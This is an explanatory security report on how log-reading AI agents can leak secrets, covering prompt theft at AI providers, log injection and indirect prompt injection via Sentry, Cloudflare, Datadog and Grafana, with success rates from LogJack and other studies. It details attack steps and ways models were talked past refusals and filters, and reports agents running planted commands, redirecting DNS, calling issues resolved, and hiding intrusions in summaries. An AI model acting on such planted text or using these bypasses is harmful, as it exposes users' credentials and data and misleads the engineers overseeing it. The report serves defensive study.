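Planted text also affects engineers and AI agents differently. Suppose the user agent field of a log entry contains a request to collect session identifiers and post them in a ticket. An engineer who reads it knows that a visitor filled in that field and would probably report an attempted attack. Fraudulent emails fool people by imitating a bank or a colleague, but no colleague sends instructions through a user agent field. An AI agent's model receives the visitor's text and the engineers' instructions in one context and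 has to infer from the text which to follow.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports monitoring advice from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that flag suspicious activity. Rules built around human habits are unreliable for agents, whose ordinary work can look like an intrusion. Rittenhouse and Johnson also want software to suspend a misbehaving agent automatically, since an agent that receives a warning will not stop to reconsider as a person might.

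They also advise companies never to combine sensitive data, text from untrusted sources and outside communication in one agent, which amounts to making premise 2, 3 or 5 false.

These comparisons are based on how people and agents work, not on a trial in which both read the same planted text. Even without a trial, it is clear that log text goes from the log platform to a screen when an engineer reads it, but also goes to the company that runs the model when an agent does.

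### Disclosure without planted instructions

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software normally sends the context again in every round. If a query returns a password in round 3 of a 20-round investigation, the model's provider receives that password 17 times, even if nobody has tricked the agent. Copies may stay in the provider's request logs, the agent's saved transcript and any ticket that quotes the entry.

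Agents also leave copies of secrets on their users' machines. When a user permanently approves a command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it saves the command along with any password in it. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way across 1,994 public GitHub repositories.

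The best evidence on what happens at the providers comes from HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, put fake secrets into about two million prompts, sent to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, and watched for anyone using the secrets. They included AWS keys for empty accounts, server passwords and unique web addresses, according to Faisal (2026) in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*. Each secret went into only one prompt to one provider, so if somebody used it, Moore could tell which prompt they had read and which model, intermediary and privacy setting it had involved.

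Attackers were stealing prompts from three AI providers, none of which knew until Moore told them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the largest theft, of roughly 200 AWS keys that Moore had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attackers took every request from those periods. Some of the keys were in requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Moore infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived.

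At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which means the provider promises not to routinely keep prompts. Moore wrote, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes this line.

In some cases the thieves tested the keys within hours, then listed stored files, searched AWS's password stores and tried to create new users to keep their access. Faisal reports that one key Moore sent on 21 October was in use the next day and still in use three weeks later. The accounts were empty, so the thieves gained nothing. Real keys would have let them go from reading prompts to changing someone's systems, much as Cursor's attacker did.

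Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace where the cheapest seller gets the request, sellers switched on logging and kept the prompts they received. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them into a login by hand. A Chinese AI lab, which Moore does not name, opened the secret addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those flagged against data collection or retention. KBY Technologies adds that someone posted one of these addresses in a workplace chat 24 days after Moore sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Moore takes this as proof that someone stored the prompt, but storing only the address would explain it equally well.

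An address in a prompt can be opened without a person reading the prompt. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account, reports an explanation from the Chinese developer MiniMax, which may or may not be the lab in Moore's study. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them, even when a request carried the no-retention flag. MiniMax has since turned the system off on the affected routes and deleted the addresses.

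OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, acted on Moore's findings. It removed three providers and withdrew the no-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It found no breach of its own systems. Moore's findings also involved three providers, but neither Moore nor OpenRouter has named theirs or said whether they are the same three. *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (杨, 2026) reports that the provider Together publicly disclosed a leak of prompts in June and July 2026.

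Moore's method detects a theft only when somebody uses the stolen secret, so it would miss a thief who waits, and three thefts is a minimum. Outsiders can't calculate a breach rate because they don't know which providers Moore tested or how many prompts each received. The prompts also were not log investigations, but a team that connects a general coding tool to its logs through a cheap reseller runs roughly the risks that Moore measured. The findings about resellers do not apply to AWS DevOps Agent, which uses Amazon's own model service, although AWS may process prompts outside the region where it stores a customer's data.

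Like providers and resellers, makers of agents hold copies, because they keep traces that can contain whatever the agent's tools returned. David reports that Notion, a maker of workplace software, told customers that the data exposed through Fireworks included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI.

In the same month Warp, which makes software that developers use to direct coding agents, disclosed that attackers had exploited one of its vendors and exposed agent traces and usage data. Bot Mutiny's *Warp Vendor Attack Exposed AI Agent Logs and Telemetry* (2026) quotes Warp's chief executive, Zach Lloyd, as saying that the company detected the operation "within hours" and that "roughly 1% of Warp users may have been impacted". Warp's website lists at least 800,000 users, so 1% would be about 8,000 people. Antipov's *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой* (2026) reports that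 Warp brought in the security company CrowdStrike and law enforcement but withheld the technical details.

Warp has not said whether the exposed traces contained prompts, source code or credentials. A trace might contain a database password, or only a list of the tools an agent called and when. Cursor's traces contained live credentials in a few cases, but Cursor collected its traces to train models, and Warp may have recorded much less.

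## Planted instructions in logs and how often models follow them

If premises 3 and 4 hold, an outsider who plants instructions in a log could choose what the agent looks for, whereas a thief who steals prompts from an AI provider gets only what happened to be in them. Premise 3, that outsiders can write text the agent reads, is easy to demonstrate. Premise 4, that models sometimes follow such text, also holds, but measured compliance rates range from 0% to 96%, depending on the model, the task, the wording and how many times the attacker can try. Most of the agents tested could run commands or change settings, so the results apply only indirectly to read-only agents.

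### Forged entries and planted instructions

Outsiders were tampering with logs long before anyone connected a language model to them. In classic log injection, which MITRE catalogues as CWE-117, an outsider uses special characters to make the log record something that never happened. Suppose the invented shop logs each failed login on its own line. An outsider types the username "anna", then a line break, then some text laid out like a log entry. A careless program writes this:

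```
2026-10-14 09:31:07 WARN  login failed for user anna
2026-10-14 09:31:08 INFO  login succeeded for user admin
```

The second entry is fake, and an engineer who trusts the file will waste time looking for an intruder. The usual fix is to escape the line break, which means the program replaces it with visible characters before writing the entry, so the whole username stays on one line.

Indirect prompt injection does not require a forged log entry. If a visitor's user agent is a paragraph of English, the web server records it accurately, and escaping does not change it because ordinary sentences contain no special characters. The text can cause harm only when a model reads it.

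An outsider can also combine the two, as in planted text that imitates the end of a log followed by an analyst's verdict. Escaping would keep the false verdict inside the visitor's field, but the model would still read it.

### How outsiders get text into the log

The simplest way to plant text in a log is through a request header, such as the user agent. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) describes how this worked in OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their email, cloud accounts and computers. OpenClaw can read its own logs when something goes wrong, and it copied two headers from incoming connections into those logs unaltered. An attacker could plant nearly 15 KB of text this way, or roughly 2,500 words. When Kerkhofs's team at Eye Security tried it, the agent recognised the planted text and refused to act on it, so premise 3 held and premise 4 did not. OpenClaw's developers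 have since fixed the flaw.

The second way an outsider can plant instructions in logs is through error messages that repeat a visitor's input. The outsider only has to find a form that fails on unusual input.

The third way uses a public key. When website code running in a visitor's browser fails, the browser sends an error report to a monitoring service. The report includes a key that identifies the company that runs the website. Every visitor's browser needs this key, so any visitor can find it in the page's source code. Sentry, a widely used error-tracking service, calls its key a DSN and documents it as safe to publish because it lets the holder send reports but not read them.

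That keeps the reports confidential, but somebody can still copy the key and report an error that never happened, choosing its message, stack trace and labels. Escaping can't prevent this kind of forged entry, because the service is built to accept reports from strangers.

One of the agent's queries still has to return the planted text, but outsiders can make this likely. They can send a fake error or a request that will be blocked, and the text then appears in the lists of unresolved errors or blocked requests that engineers ask agents to review.

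### Tenet's attacks through Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog

The best-known demonstrations come from Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up that sells protection against hijacked agents. Tenet calls the first one "Agentjacking". Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describe the steps:

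1. The attacker copies a company's Sentry key from its website.
2. The attacker sends Sentry a fake error report. Part of the message imitates the layout of Sentry's own advice and recommends a command as the fix.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, and the agent fetches the report through MCP.
4. The agent runs the command on the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions.

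In Tenet's version, the command downloaded a small program from a public software library. The program checked what a thief could have reached, including cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives a success rate of 85% across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, three popular coding agents, but not the number of attempts. Tenet Security also reports that more than 100 agents acted on its fake errors. Accounts differ on what these agents were. Tenet describes "controlled testing" but also reports confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Infosecurity Magazine writes of more than 100 "real-world targets". At least some seem to have been agents that companies were using in their work.

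Tenet presented the second demonstration, "GhostJacking", at the DEF CON hacker conference on 9 August 2026. It covered three services.

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. When its firewall blocks a suspicious request, it logs the request word for word, as SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains. Tenet sent a request that the firewall was sure to block. Its user-agent field imitated the output of a security scanner and reported a problem with the company's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to send a domain's traffic. The firewall correctly blocked the request, which put the planted text in the log. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent changed the records so that web and email traffic could go to the attacker, then reported the issue as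 resolved.

SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the attack worked 90% of the time against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. Other reports give the rate as nine times out of ten. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%.

The Datadog attack used another public key, the client token, to plant a fake urgent alert. Claude Code read the alert and ran the attacker's command, which sent out secrets from the developer's environment, including cloud credentials. This is the closest result in Tenet's work to the outcome predicted from the five premises, because text planted in a log led to stolen secrets. But the secrets came from the developer's computer rather than from the log, and the agent had to be able to run commands.

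The new Sentry attack involved two agents, Cursor and Seer, which is Sentry's own agent for analysing errors. When Cursor queries Sentry about an error, Seer reads the fake report and returns an analysis that includes the attacker's fix, which Cursor then runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes this as getting Seer to "vouch" for the attacker. A coding agent that rejects every error report from a stranger might still accept the fix, because it appears to come from Sentry.

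#### How many organisations are exposed

Tenet counted something different for each service:

| Service | What Tenet counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry | Organisations whose public key accepted injected reports | 2,388 |
| Cloudflare | Organisations with a potentially susceptible agent connection | At least 48, including 6 in the Fortune 500 |
| Datadog | Client tokens found in public web pages and their headers | More than 2,700 |

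The Cloudflare figure is the most informative because it counts organisations that appear to have connected an agent. A company on the Sentry list is at risk only if it also has an agent that reads its Sentry reports and can run commands, and Tenet doesn't know how many of them have one.

Some reports give much larger numbers. Forkast reports the conference talk's estimate that more than 15,000 organisations are exposed through Cloudflare. Infosecurity Magazine opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, which seems to be based on the share that use these services (42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog). A company that uses Cloudflare is exposed to this attack only if it also has an agent that reads the firewall's log and has permission to change DNS records.

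#### What the vendors replied

Tenet reported the first attack to Sentry on 3 June and published it six days later. The Next Web reports that Sentry accepted the finding but did not change the underlying design, saying the flaw was "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one string, but an attacker can avoid the filter by using different wording.

For all three services, Tenet says it reported everything and the vendors fixed what they could before the talk. It also says the platforms acknowledge that they cannot close the gap on their end. The news reports quote no statement from Cloudflare or Datadog.

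Sentry's position is reasonable, because a service that accepts error reports from every visitor's browser cannot tell which reports are genuine or see what a customer's agent does with them. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, doesn't dispute this. He told TechSpective (2026) that the model's developer is in a similar position, because it cannot know which commands are normal inside a given company. That leaves the problem to the company that connects the agent to its error tracker, and that company may not realise that strangers can write to the tracker.

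#### What the agents had to be able to do

All of these attacks ended with an agent running a command or changing a setting. Sentry's MCP server only returned text, and the coding agent acted on it through its separate command-line access. In the Cloudflare demonstration, the agent had one connection for reading and another for making changes. A read-only agent would have received the same text but could not have installed a program or redirected a domain.

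Seer is a partial exception. Its only role in the attack was to read a report and write an analysis, as a read-only agent does, and the planted text got into the analysis. Seer passed on a false fix rather than a secret, but this is evidence that outsiders can influence what such an agent reports.

### LogJack

Tenet has a product to sell, and it chose the targets used to produce its figures. Shah, an independent researcher, ran a more systematic test called LogJack in April 2026. Eight models received the same planted texts under the same conditions.

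LogJack has 42 texts. Of these, 26 contain planted instructions to copy data or make changes such as widening permissions or altering settings. Another six contain instructions to download or run the attacker's code. The remaining ten describe realistic faults and contain no attack. Shah stored all of them in a real AWS account as application logs, error reports, build output and audit records, surrounded by ordinary material.

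The attacks come in three levels of disguise. Obvious attacks state that they override the model's instructions. Disguised ones read like routine advice from an operations team and cite invented procedure numbers. Obfuscated ones split the command over several lines or hide it in structured data.

Each model had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing actually ran. Each model met each attack five times, which makes 160 trials per model (32 × 5) for each of three sets of instructions:

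- **Active:** the model may investigate and fix problems.
- **Passive:** the same, plus an order to report its findings and not to execute any fixes.
- **Encouraged:** the model must use its tools, and should carry out a fix as soon as it finds one.

Shah's main measure is the hijack rate, the share of trials in which the model's first dangerous command copied the planted one exactly. The influence rate is the share of trials with any dangerous command, whether or not it matched the planted one.

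| Model | Hijacked (active) | Any dangerous command (active) | Noticed the attack (active) | Hijacked (passive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
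| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

Disguising the instructions made a large difference. GPT-4o followed one disguised attack in all five trials and one obvious attack in none. Devstral ran a planted command, and its stated reason was that the logs documented the fix. That is reasonable to believe about many logs, and companies buy these agents partly to find such fixes.

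The six attacks that tried to run outside code worked at least sometimes on six of the eight models, but never on either Claude model. Encouraging the models usually raised the number of successes, for example from 22 to 28 out of 30 for GPT-4o. For Llama, the number fell from 29 to 19, and Shah does not explain why.

#### Noticing an attack and resisting it

The two Claude models detected most of the attacks, but both still issued dangerous commands in a fair number of trials. The models wrote most of these commands themselves, and Shah attributes them to the influence of the planted text.

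Judging by the trials with harmless texts, that explanation fits Opus 4.6 better than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 issued dangerous commands in none of the 50 trials with harmless texts and in 31 of the 160 with planted ones (19.4%), so the planted text probably did have an effect. Opus 4.6 issued them in 9 of 50 harmless trials (18%) and 25 of 160 attacked ones (15.6%), so it may simply have tended to attempt repairs whether or not the text was planted. The comparison is rough because some of the harmless texts describe finished repairs, which a model could mistake for work still to do.

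In one unusual failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a text as suspicious and removed the part of its command that would have sent data to an outside address. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting in the production system.

#### Filters that missed the attacks

Cloud companies sell filters that inspect text for prompt injection before a model reads it. Shah ran every log through three of these filters and an open-source classifier, all set to record their results without blocking anything. Google's filter caught none of the 32 attacks. Microsoft's caught only the most obvious one. The open-source classifier also caught one, but it flagged a harmless text as well. Amazon's filter does not inspect tool call results, so it never examined the logs.

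The filters detected the same planted texts when Shah removed the log formatting. The likely reason is that developers train such filters mostly on blunt attacks typed into a chat. A timestamp, a service name and a stack trace make the same words look like ordinary operations text. Shah reported the results to Google, which replied that ways around its safety filters fall outside its reward programme, however serious they are.

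#### Limits of the test

LogJack's software stopped each trial at the first dangerous command, which it recognised by matching patterns that nobody has validated. Shah wrote all the attacks by hand and fixed them in advance. The developers of all eight models have since released newer ones, and Shah did not test any of the commercial debugging agents.

LogJack did not test whether read-only agents disclose secrets, so its results don't set an upper bound on that harm. Shah writes that the results are an upper bound on the harm an attack could do where real agents have only read-only tools, but this follows only for the harms LogJack measured, since an agent that can't run commands can't be tricked into running one.

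### Planted text against a model with no tools

*Poisoning the Watchtower* is in one way closer to the read-only case, because its model had no tools and could only read log entries and write about them. In its scenario, a security team uses a model to review logs, and an attacker wants the model to overlook an intrusion.

In their study, Pandey and Bhujang generated artificial logs in which 120 of every 200 entries recorded an attack, such as an attempt to break into a database. They planted text in one visitor-controlled field of each attack entry. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then classified each entry as harmless or malicious, summarised it, or recommended what to do about it.

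The planted text came in four classes. These are the success rates with no defences in place:

| Class of planted text | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override: tells the model to disregard its instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| Persona hijack: claims to come from somebody in authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Context manipulation: imitates the end of the log, followed by a verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
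| Obfuscated payload: dresses an instruction up as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best-known attack, telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, rarely worked. Impersonating a security administrator or imitating the log's format worked much better. LogJack's and Tenet's most effective texts also looked like they belonged in the log.

Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt, and producing them is the purpose of a read-only agent. When context manipulation succeeded, the summary almost always left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, rather than labelling the entry harmless outright. A monitoring program that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these summaries. The 0% for obfuscated text suggests that the model didn't drop attacks from its summaries when the planted text had no effect on it.

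The study also tried three defences. Averaged over all classes and jobs, the success rate fell from 26.6% to 17.3% with each field labelled and the model told that the contents were untrusted, to 13.2% with suspicious phrases deleted from the log, and to 11.8% with the model restricted to a few fixed answers. The strictest defence was not always the best, since persona hijacks fooled the classifier in 15% of cases with labelled fields but in 33% when the model also had to choose from fixed answers.

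Each figure is based on 120 attacked entries, so differences of less than about eight percentage points could be chance. More importantly, the study tested one small, old model on artificial logs, and its own results show how quickly such findings go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, which was based on earlier research, predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time with no defences, but GPT-4o-mini classified none of those entries as harmless. A current model might differ from GPT-4o-mini just as much.

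### Whether it helps to warn the model

Companies can add a line to an agent's instructions for free to guard against planted commands, but the three sets of tests seem to disagree on whether this works. Tenet told coding agents to treat the results of tool calls as untrusted, and they ran the planted command anyway. Labelling log fields as untrusted had mixed results in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. In LogJack, telling models not to execute fixes cut hijacking to under 2% for seven of the eight models.

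LogJack's order forbids a type of action, so a model can obey it without deciding whether any text is trustworthy. A warning about untrusted data requires the model to make that decision each time, and to recognise that its proposed fix came from an outsider. Sternberg told TechSpective that agents do not recognise this because, once they have found what looks like a real problem, they treat the fix as the result of their own investigation, so the warning never seems to apply.

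Tenet has not published a test of that explanation, but the figures in *Poisoning the Watchtower* are consistent with it. Labelling the fields cut the success rate of false claims of authority from 68% to 15% when the model was classifying entries. The same labels reduced the success rate of context manipulation, which looks like part of the log rather than an order, only from 96% to 75% in summaries.

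The instruction that worked in LogJack, which told models to investigate and report but not to act, would do little to protect a read-only agent. An outsider who wants session identifiers from the invented shop needs the agent to run another log query and quote the results, and the instruction allows both.

### Current models and attackers who keep trying

LogJack never hijacked Sonnet 4.6 in 160 active trials, but Tenet's Cloudflare attack succeeded against the same model nine times out of ten. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because LogJack counted a hijack only when the model copied a planted command exactly. Tenet's text described a false problem and the agent made the change in response, which LogJack might have scored as influence rather than a hijack. The two tests also gave the model different tools and instructions.

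The attackers' freedom to revise their text probably explains more. Tenet rewrote its attacks, while Shah's were fixed. In one experiment, Tenet had an AI agent do the rewriting. According to SecurityWeek, each refusal by the target revealed the wording it would accept, until the attack worked. Both agents ran in a laboratory, in separate sessions with their memory switched off. A real attacker could install the same product, plant text in their own logs and revise it privately until the agent complies, then plant only the working version in the victim's logs.

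A single model's results can vary enormously with the setting. These are the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in LogJack:

| Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| LogJack, active instructions | 1 | 8.8% |
| Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

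All the figures except LogJack's come from Anthropic's own tests, as VentureBeat reports. A buyer who saw only the first row would wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

#### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, an attacker who made *n* attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures, from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, that allow a comparison:

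| Attempts | Predicted, if attempts were independent | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Repeated attempts helped attackers a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. An attacker succeeds in the easier ones early and then makes little progress in the rest.

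An outsider can plant text in a public website's log thousands of times with almost no effort. However, an attempt can work only if an agent retrieves the text, and the attacker may not learn whether it worked. The repetition might also attract attention, though LogJack's results suggest that companies shouldn't rely on injection filters to detect the planted text.

#### The newest figures

Models' resistance to planted instructions has improved quickly since then. Developers publish their injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) on 24 July 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports the main results. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On Gray Swan's general test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time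 against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Attackers with only ten attempts had succeeded 33.6% of the time against Opus 4.5, although the two tests may not have used the same attacks.

No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is a very good result, but a true success rate of about 2% could plausibly produce it too. Applying the result to real attacks also assumes that the scenarios resemble what attackers will try.

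Adaptive attacks still succeed occasionally. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports a 0.41% success rate against Fable 5 in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeed, 200 attempts would produce 0.8 successes on average.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded from the same system card that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and that Anthropic had given this little prominence under a reassuring headline. Both can be true, because a system card contains several injection tests and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. The analysis found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation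 for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's figures show that a later model, GPT-5.6, rarely failed when an attacker typed instructions directly into the chat, but that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports. Instructions planted in logs belong to the second group because the model reads logs through a tool.

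Buyers can't easily compare developers on these numbers. VentureBeat compared what four developers publish and found that they use different benchmarks and different kinds of document. For example, Anthropic uses outside tests and an internal set of browser scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card relies on an internal test of connected services. The test scenarios mainly cover browsing, coding and operating a computer, so a model's score may not predict how it handles disguised text in a production log.

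### Whether a read-only agent would reveal a secret

None of these tests measured how often planted instructions lead an agent that can only read logs to reveal a secret, which is the rate that matters most to the argument. LogJack counted commands, *Poisoning the Watchtower* counted misleading conclusions, and Tenet's agents could take actions.

The security company Reco has run a closer test, which feeds agents planted instructions through tool-call results and other routes. It scores five risks, including the disclosure of secrets and private data. Anthropic's Fable model received an overall risk score of 0.044, which Reco classes as low. That score combines all five risks, so it doesn't give a rate for disclosure, and the test was not about logs or limited to read-only agents. The Next Web also mentions a test in which somebody tricked an AI email agent into leaking AWS keys, but unlike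 most log agents, an email agent can send messages to strangers.

Models may follow planted requests for secrets less often than they followed the instructions in LogJack. A request to collect session identifiers and put them in a ticket is more suspicious in itself than a request to restart a service. Developers also train models to be careful with passwords, and the newest models resist most planted instructions of any kind.

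The rate could also be higher than for commands, because querying logs is a log agent's routine work and there would be no dangerous command for the model to refuse or a filter to catch. The attacker could also avoid asking for secrets by name. For example, they could plant text that looks like a diagnostic procedure and recommends including the full login entries from the past ten minutes in the report. Engineers often want agents to include such entries, which might contain live tokens.

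Researchers could measure how often models follow planted instructions without much difficulty. They would give an agent only query tools, put canary tokens (fake secrets) in some log entries and planted instructions in others, and count how often the fake secrets appeared in the agent's reports. They would also need to run the same investigations without the planted instructions, because an agent may quote a password from a log unprompted.

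## How a secret gets from the agent to an attacker

When an agent quotes a session identifier in its report, the engineer sees it. The outsider who planted the instructions can see it only if they also have an output channel they can observe (premise 5). Researchers have extracted data from AI products through all the common channels, but none of the best-known demonstrations took a working secret from a production log.

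In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the possible channels "almost limitless". He points out that any tool that can make a web request can send a secret to an attacker, whether by contacting another service, loading an image or offering the user a link.

### Links a user may click

Most AI products write their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation to mark headings, links and images. The program that displays the answer shows a link's text but hides its address, which can carry data. In `https://shop.example/search?q=red+kettle`, everything after the question mark is data for the server. If a model puts a session identifier there and the engineer clicks the link, the engineer's browser sends the identifier to whoever runs the server.

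*The Trifecta*, by the security company Tenable, describes an attack of this type on Gemini Cloud Assist, Google Cloud's assistant. Tenable's researchers sent a web request to a test program on Google Cloud with planted text in the user-agent header, which Google Cloud logged. The text imitated the end of its own field so that the model would read the rest as instructions instead of as part of the log entry.

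A researcher playing the victim then pressed a button labelled "Explain this log entry". The summary contained the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page, a fake login page that collects passwords. The interface hid most of the log text unless the user opened "Additional prompt details", so a real victim would probably have seen the link without the text that produced it. According to Tenable, a general question about why an application was failing for some users could also have led Gemini to the entry, without the victim selecting it.

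Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it was fixed. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Google stopped rendering links in log summaries, so the full address now appears as ordinary text. An engineer can still copy the address into a browser, but can see where it leads first.

This is good evidence for premises 3 and 4, because text from a stranger reached a real log assistant and changed its answer. It supports only part of premise 5. The link worked, but it carried no data out of the log, and in Tenable's video the victim gave away a password by typing it into the fake page. Tenable wrote that it "should be possible" for an attacker to make Gemini look up weaknesses in the company's cloud settings and put the results in a link, but did not show this.

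### Images that load by themselves

Images are more dangerous than links because nobody has to click. A browser requests an image as soon as the answer appears, and the image's address can carry data just as a link's can. The image doesn't have to exist, because the request itself carries the data to the attacker.

#### GrafanaGhost

Many companies use Grafana to view their measurements and logs, and it has an AI assistant. In April 2026 the security company Noma announced an attack on the assistant that it called GrafanaGhost. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* and SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* give Noma's account:

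1. The attacker gets hidden instructions into data that Grafana stores, using a specially written web address.
2. A user works with the log entries, and the assistant reads the instructions.
3. The instructions tell the assistant to show an image from the attacker's server, with the company's data in the image's address.
4. The user's browser requests the image and so delivers the data.

Grafana had two defences against this. The first was software that was supposed to block images from other websites, but it accepted any address beginning with a slash as part of the same site. Secure Blink's *Grafana Ghost raises the alarm* explains that browsers treat an address beginning with two slashes as a different site. The second defence was the model, which refused the instructions until Noma's researchers found a keyword that made them look legitimate.

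Noma said the attack needed no action from the user beyond ordinary work. Grafana Labs fixed the image check but rejected that description. Its security chief, Joe McManus, said a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the logs, even after it had pointed out that they were malicious. Noma replied that the attack took fewer than two steps and that users saw no warning, according to daily.dev's *Grafana patches AI bug that could have leaked user data*.

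The two companies disagree mainly about premise 4. Both accept that the image check had a flaw, and McManus's own statement places the malicious instructions in the logs, which supports premise 3. But if Grafana is right, the attack works only when an engineer keeps telling the assistant to follow those instructions, which would rarely happen. Noma also described the stolen material as sensitive business data, so GrafanaGhost provides little evidence about whether the assistant would have revealed a password.

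#### OpenHands and OpenAI's log viewer

Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* (August 2025) describes an attack in which text planted on a web page made OpenHands, a coding agent, send a real GitHub access token from the machine where it ran to the researcher's server. The model refused to hand over the token, but complied when the text described it by a fragment of its usual pattern. OpenHands also had a filter that hid the token in answers, but encoding the token got it past the filter, and an image request then carried it to the server. The attack demonstrates premises 4 and 5 with a real secret, but it involved no logs, and OpenHands is not a read-only agent because it can run commands.

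Opening a log can send the data in it to an attacker. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a mock application that helped a bank check its customers' identities. One of its six data sources contained planted text that made the model include an image in its answer, with the customer's personal data in the image's address. A second model flagged the answer, and the application blocked it. A developer then opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer to investigate. The viewer displayed the blocked answer as Markdown and loaded the image, which sent the data to the attacker.

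PromptArmor, another security company, reported this in November 2025. The firm that handles such reports for OpenAI closed it as "not applicable", but OpenAI reopened it in January 2026 and started on a fix. The demonstration covers premises 4 and 5, but with customer data from the application rather than secrets from a log search. If a log agent's saved transcript contains a dangerous answer, an engineer who reviews it months later in a different program can still set off the request.

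### Web requests whose address carries data

Fetching a web page counts as reading, but it also sends the page's address to the server, where the server's owner can read it. In the invented shop's log, the visitor who requested `/search?q=red+kettle` got only an error message, but the shop still learned that somebody wanted a red kettle. An attacker can run a website and lead the agent to request an address on it that ends in a secret, which then appears in the attacker's server log.

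Tenable's researchers got Gemini to leak a mock victim's saved information through its browsing tool. Gemini refused a plain request to send the information to an outside site, but sent it when the researchers copied the wording of its internal tool calls, which the "Show thinking" feature had revealed. Their server recorded a request with the data in the URL. Google has since blocked this route.

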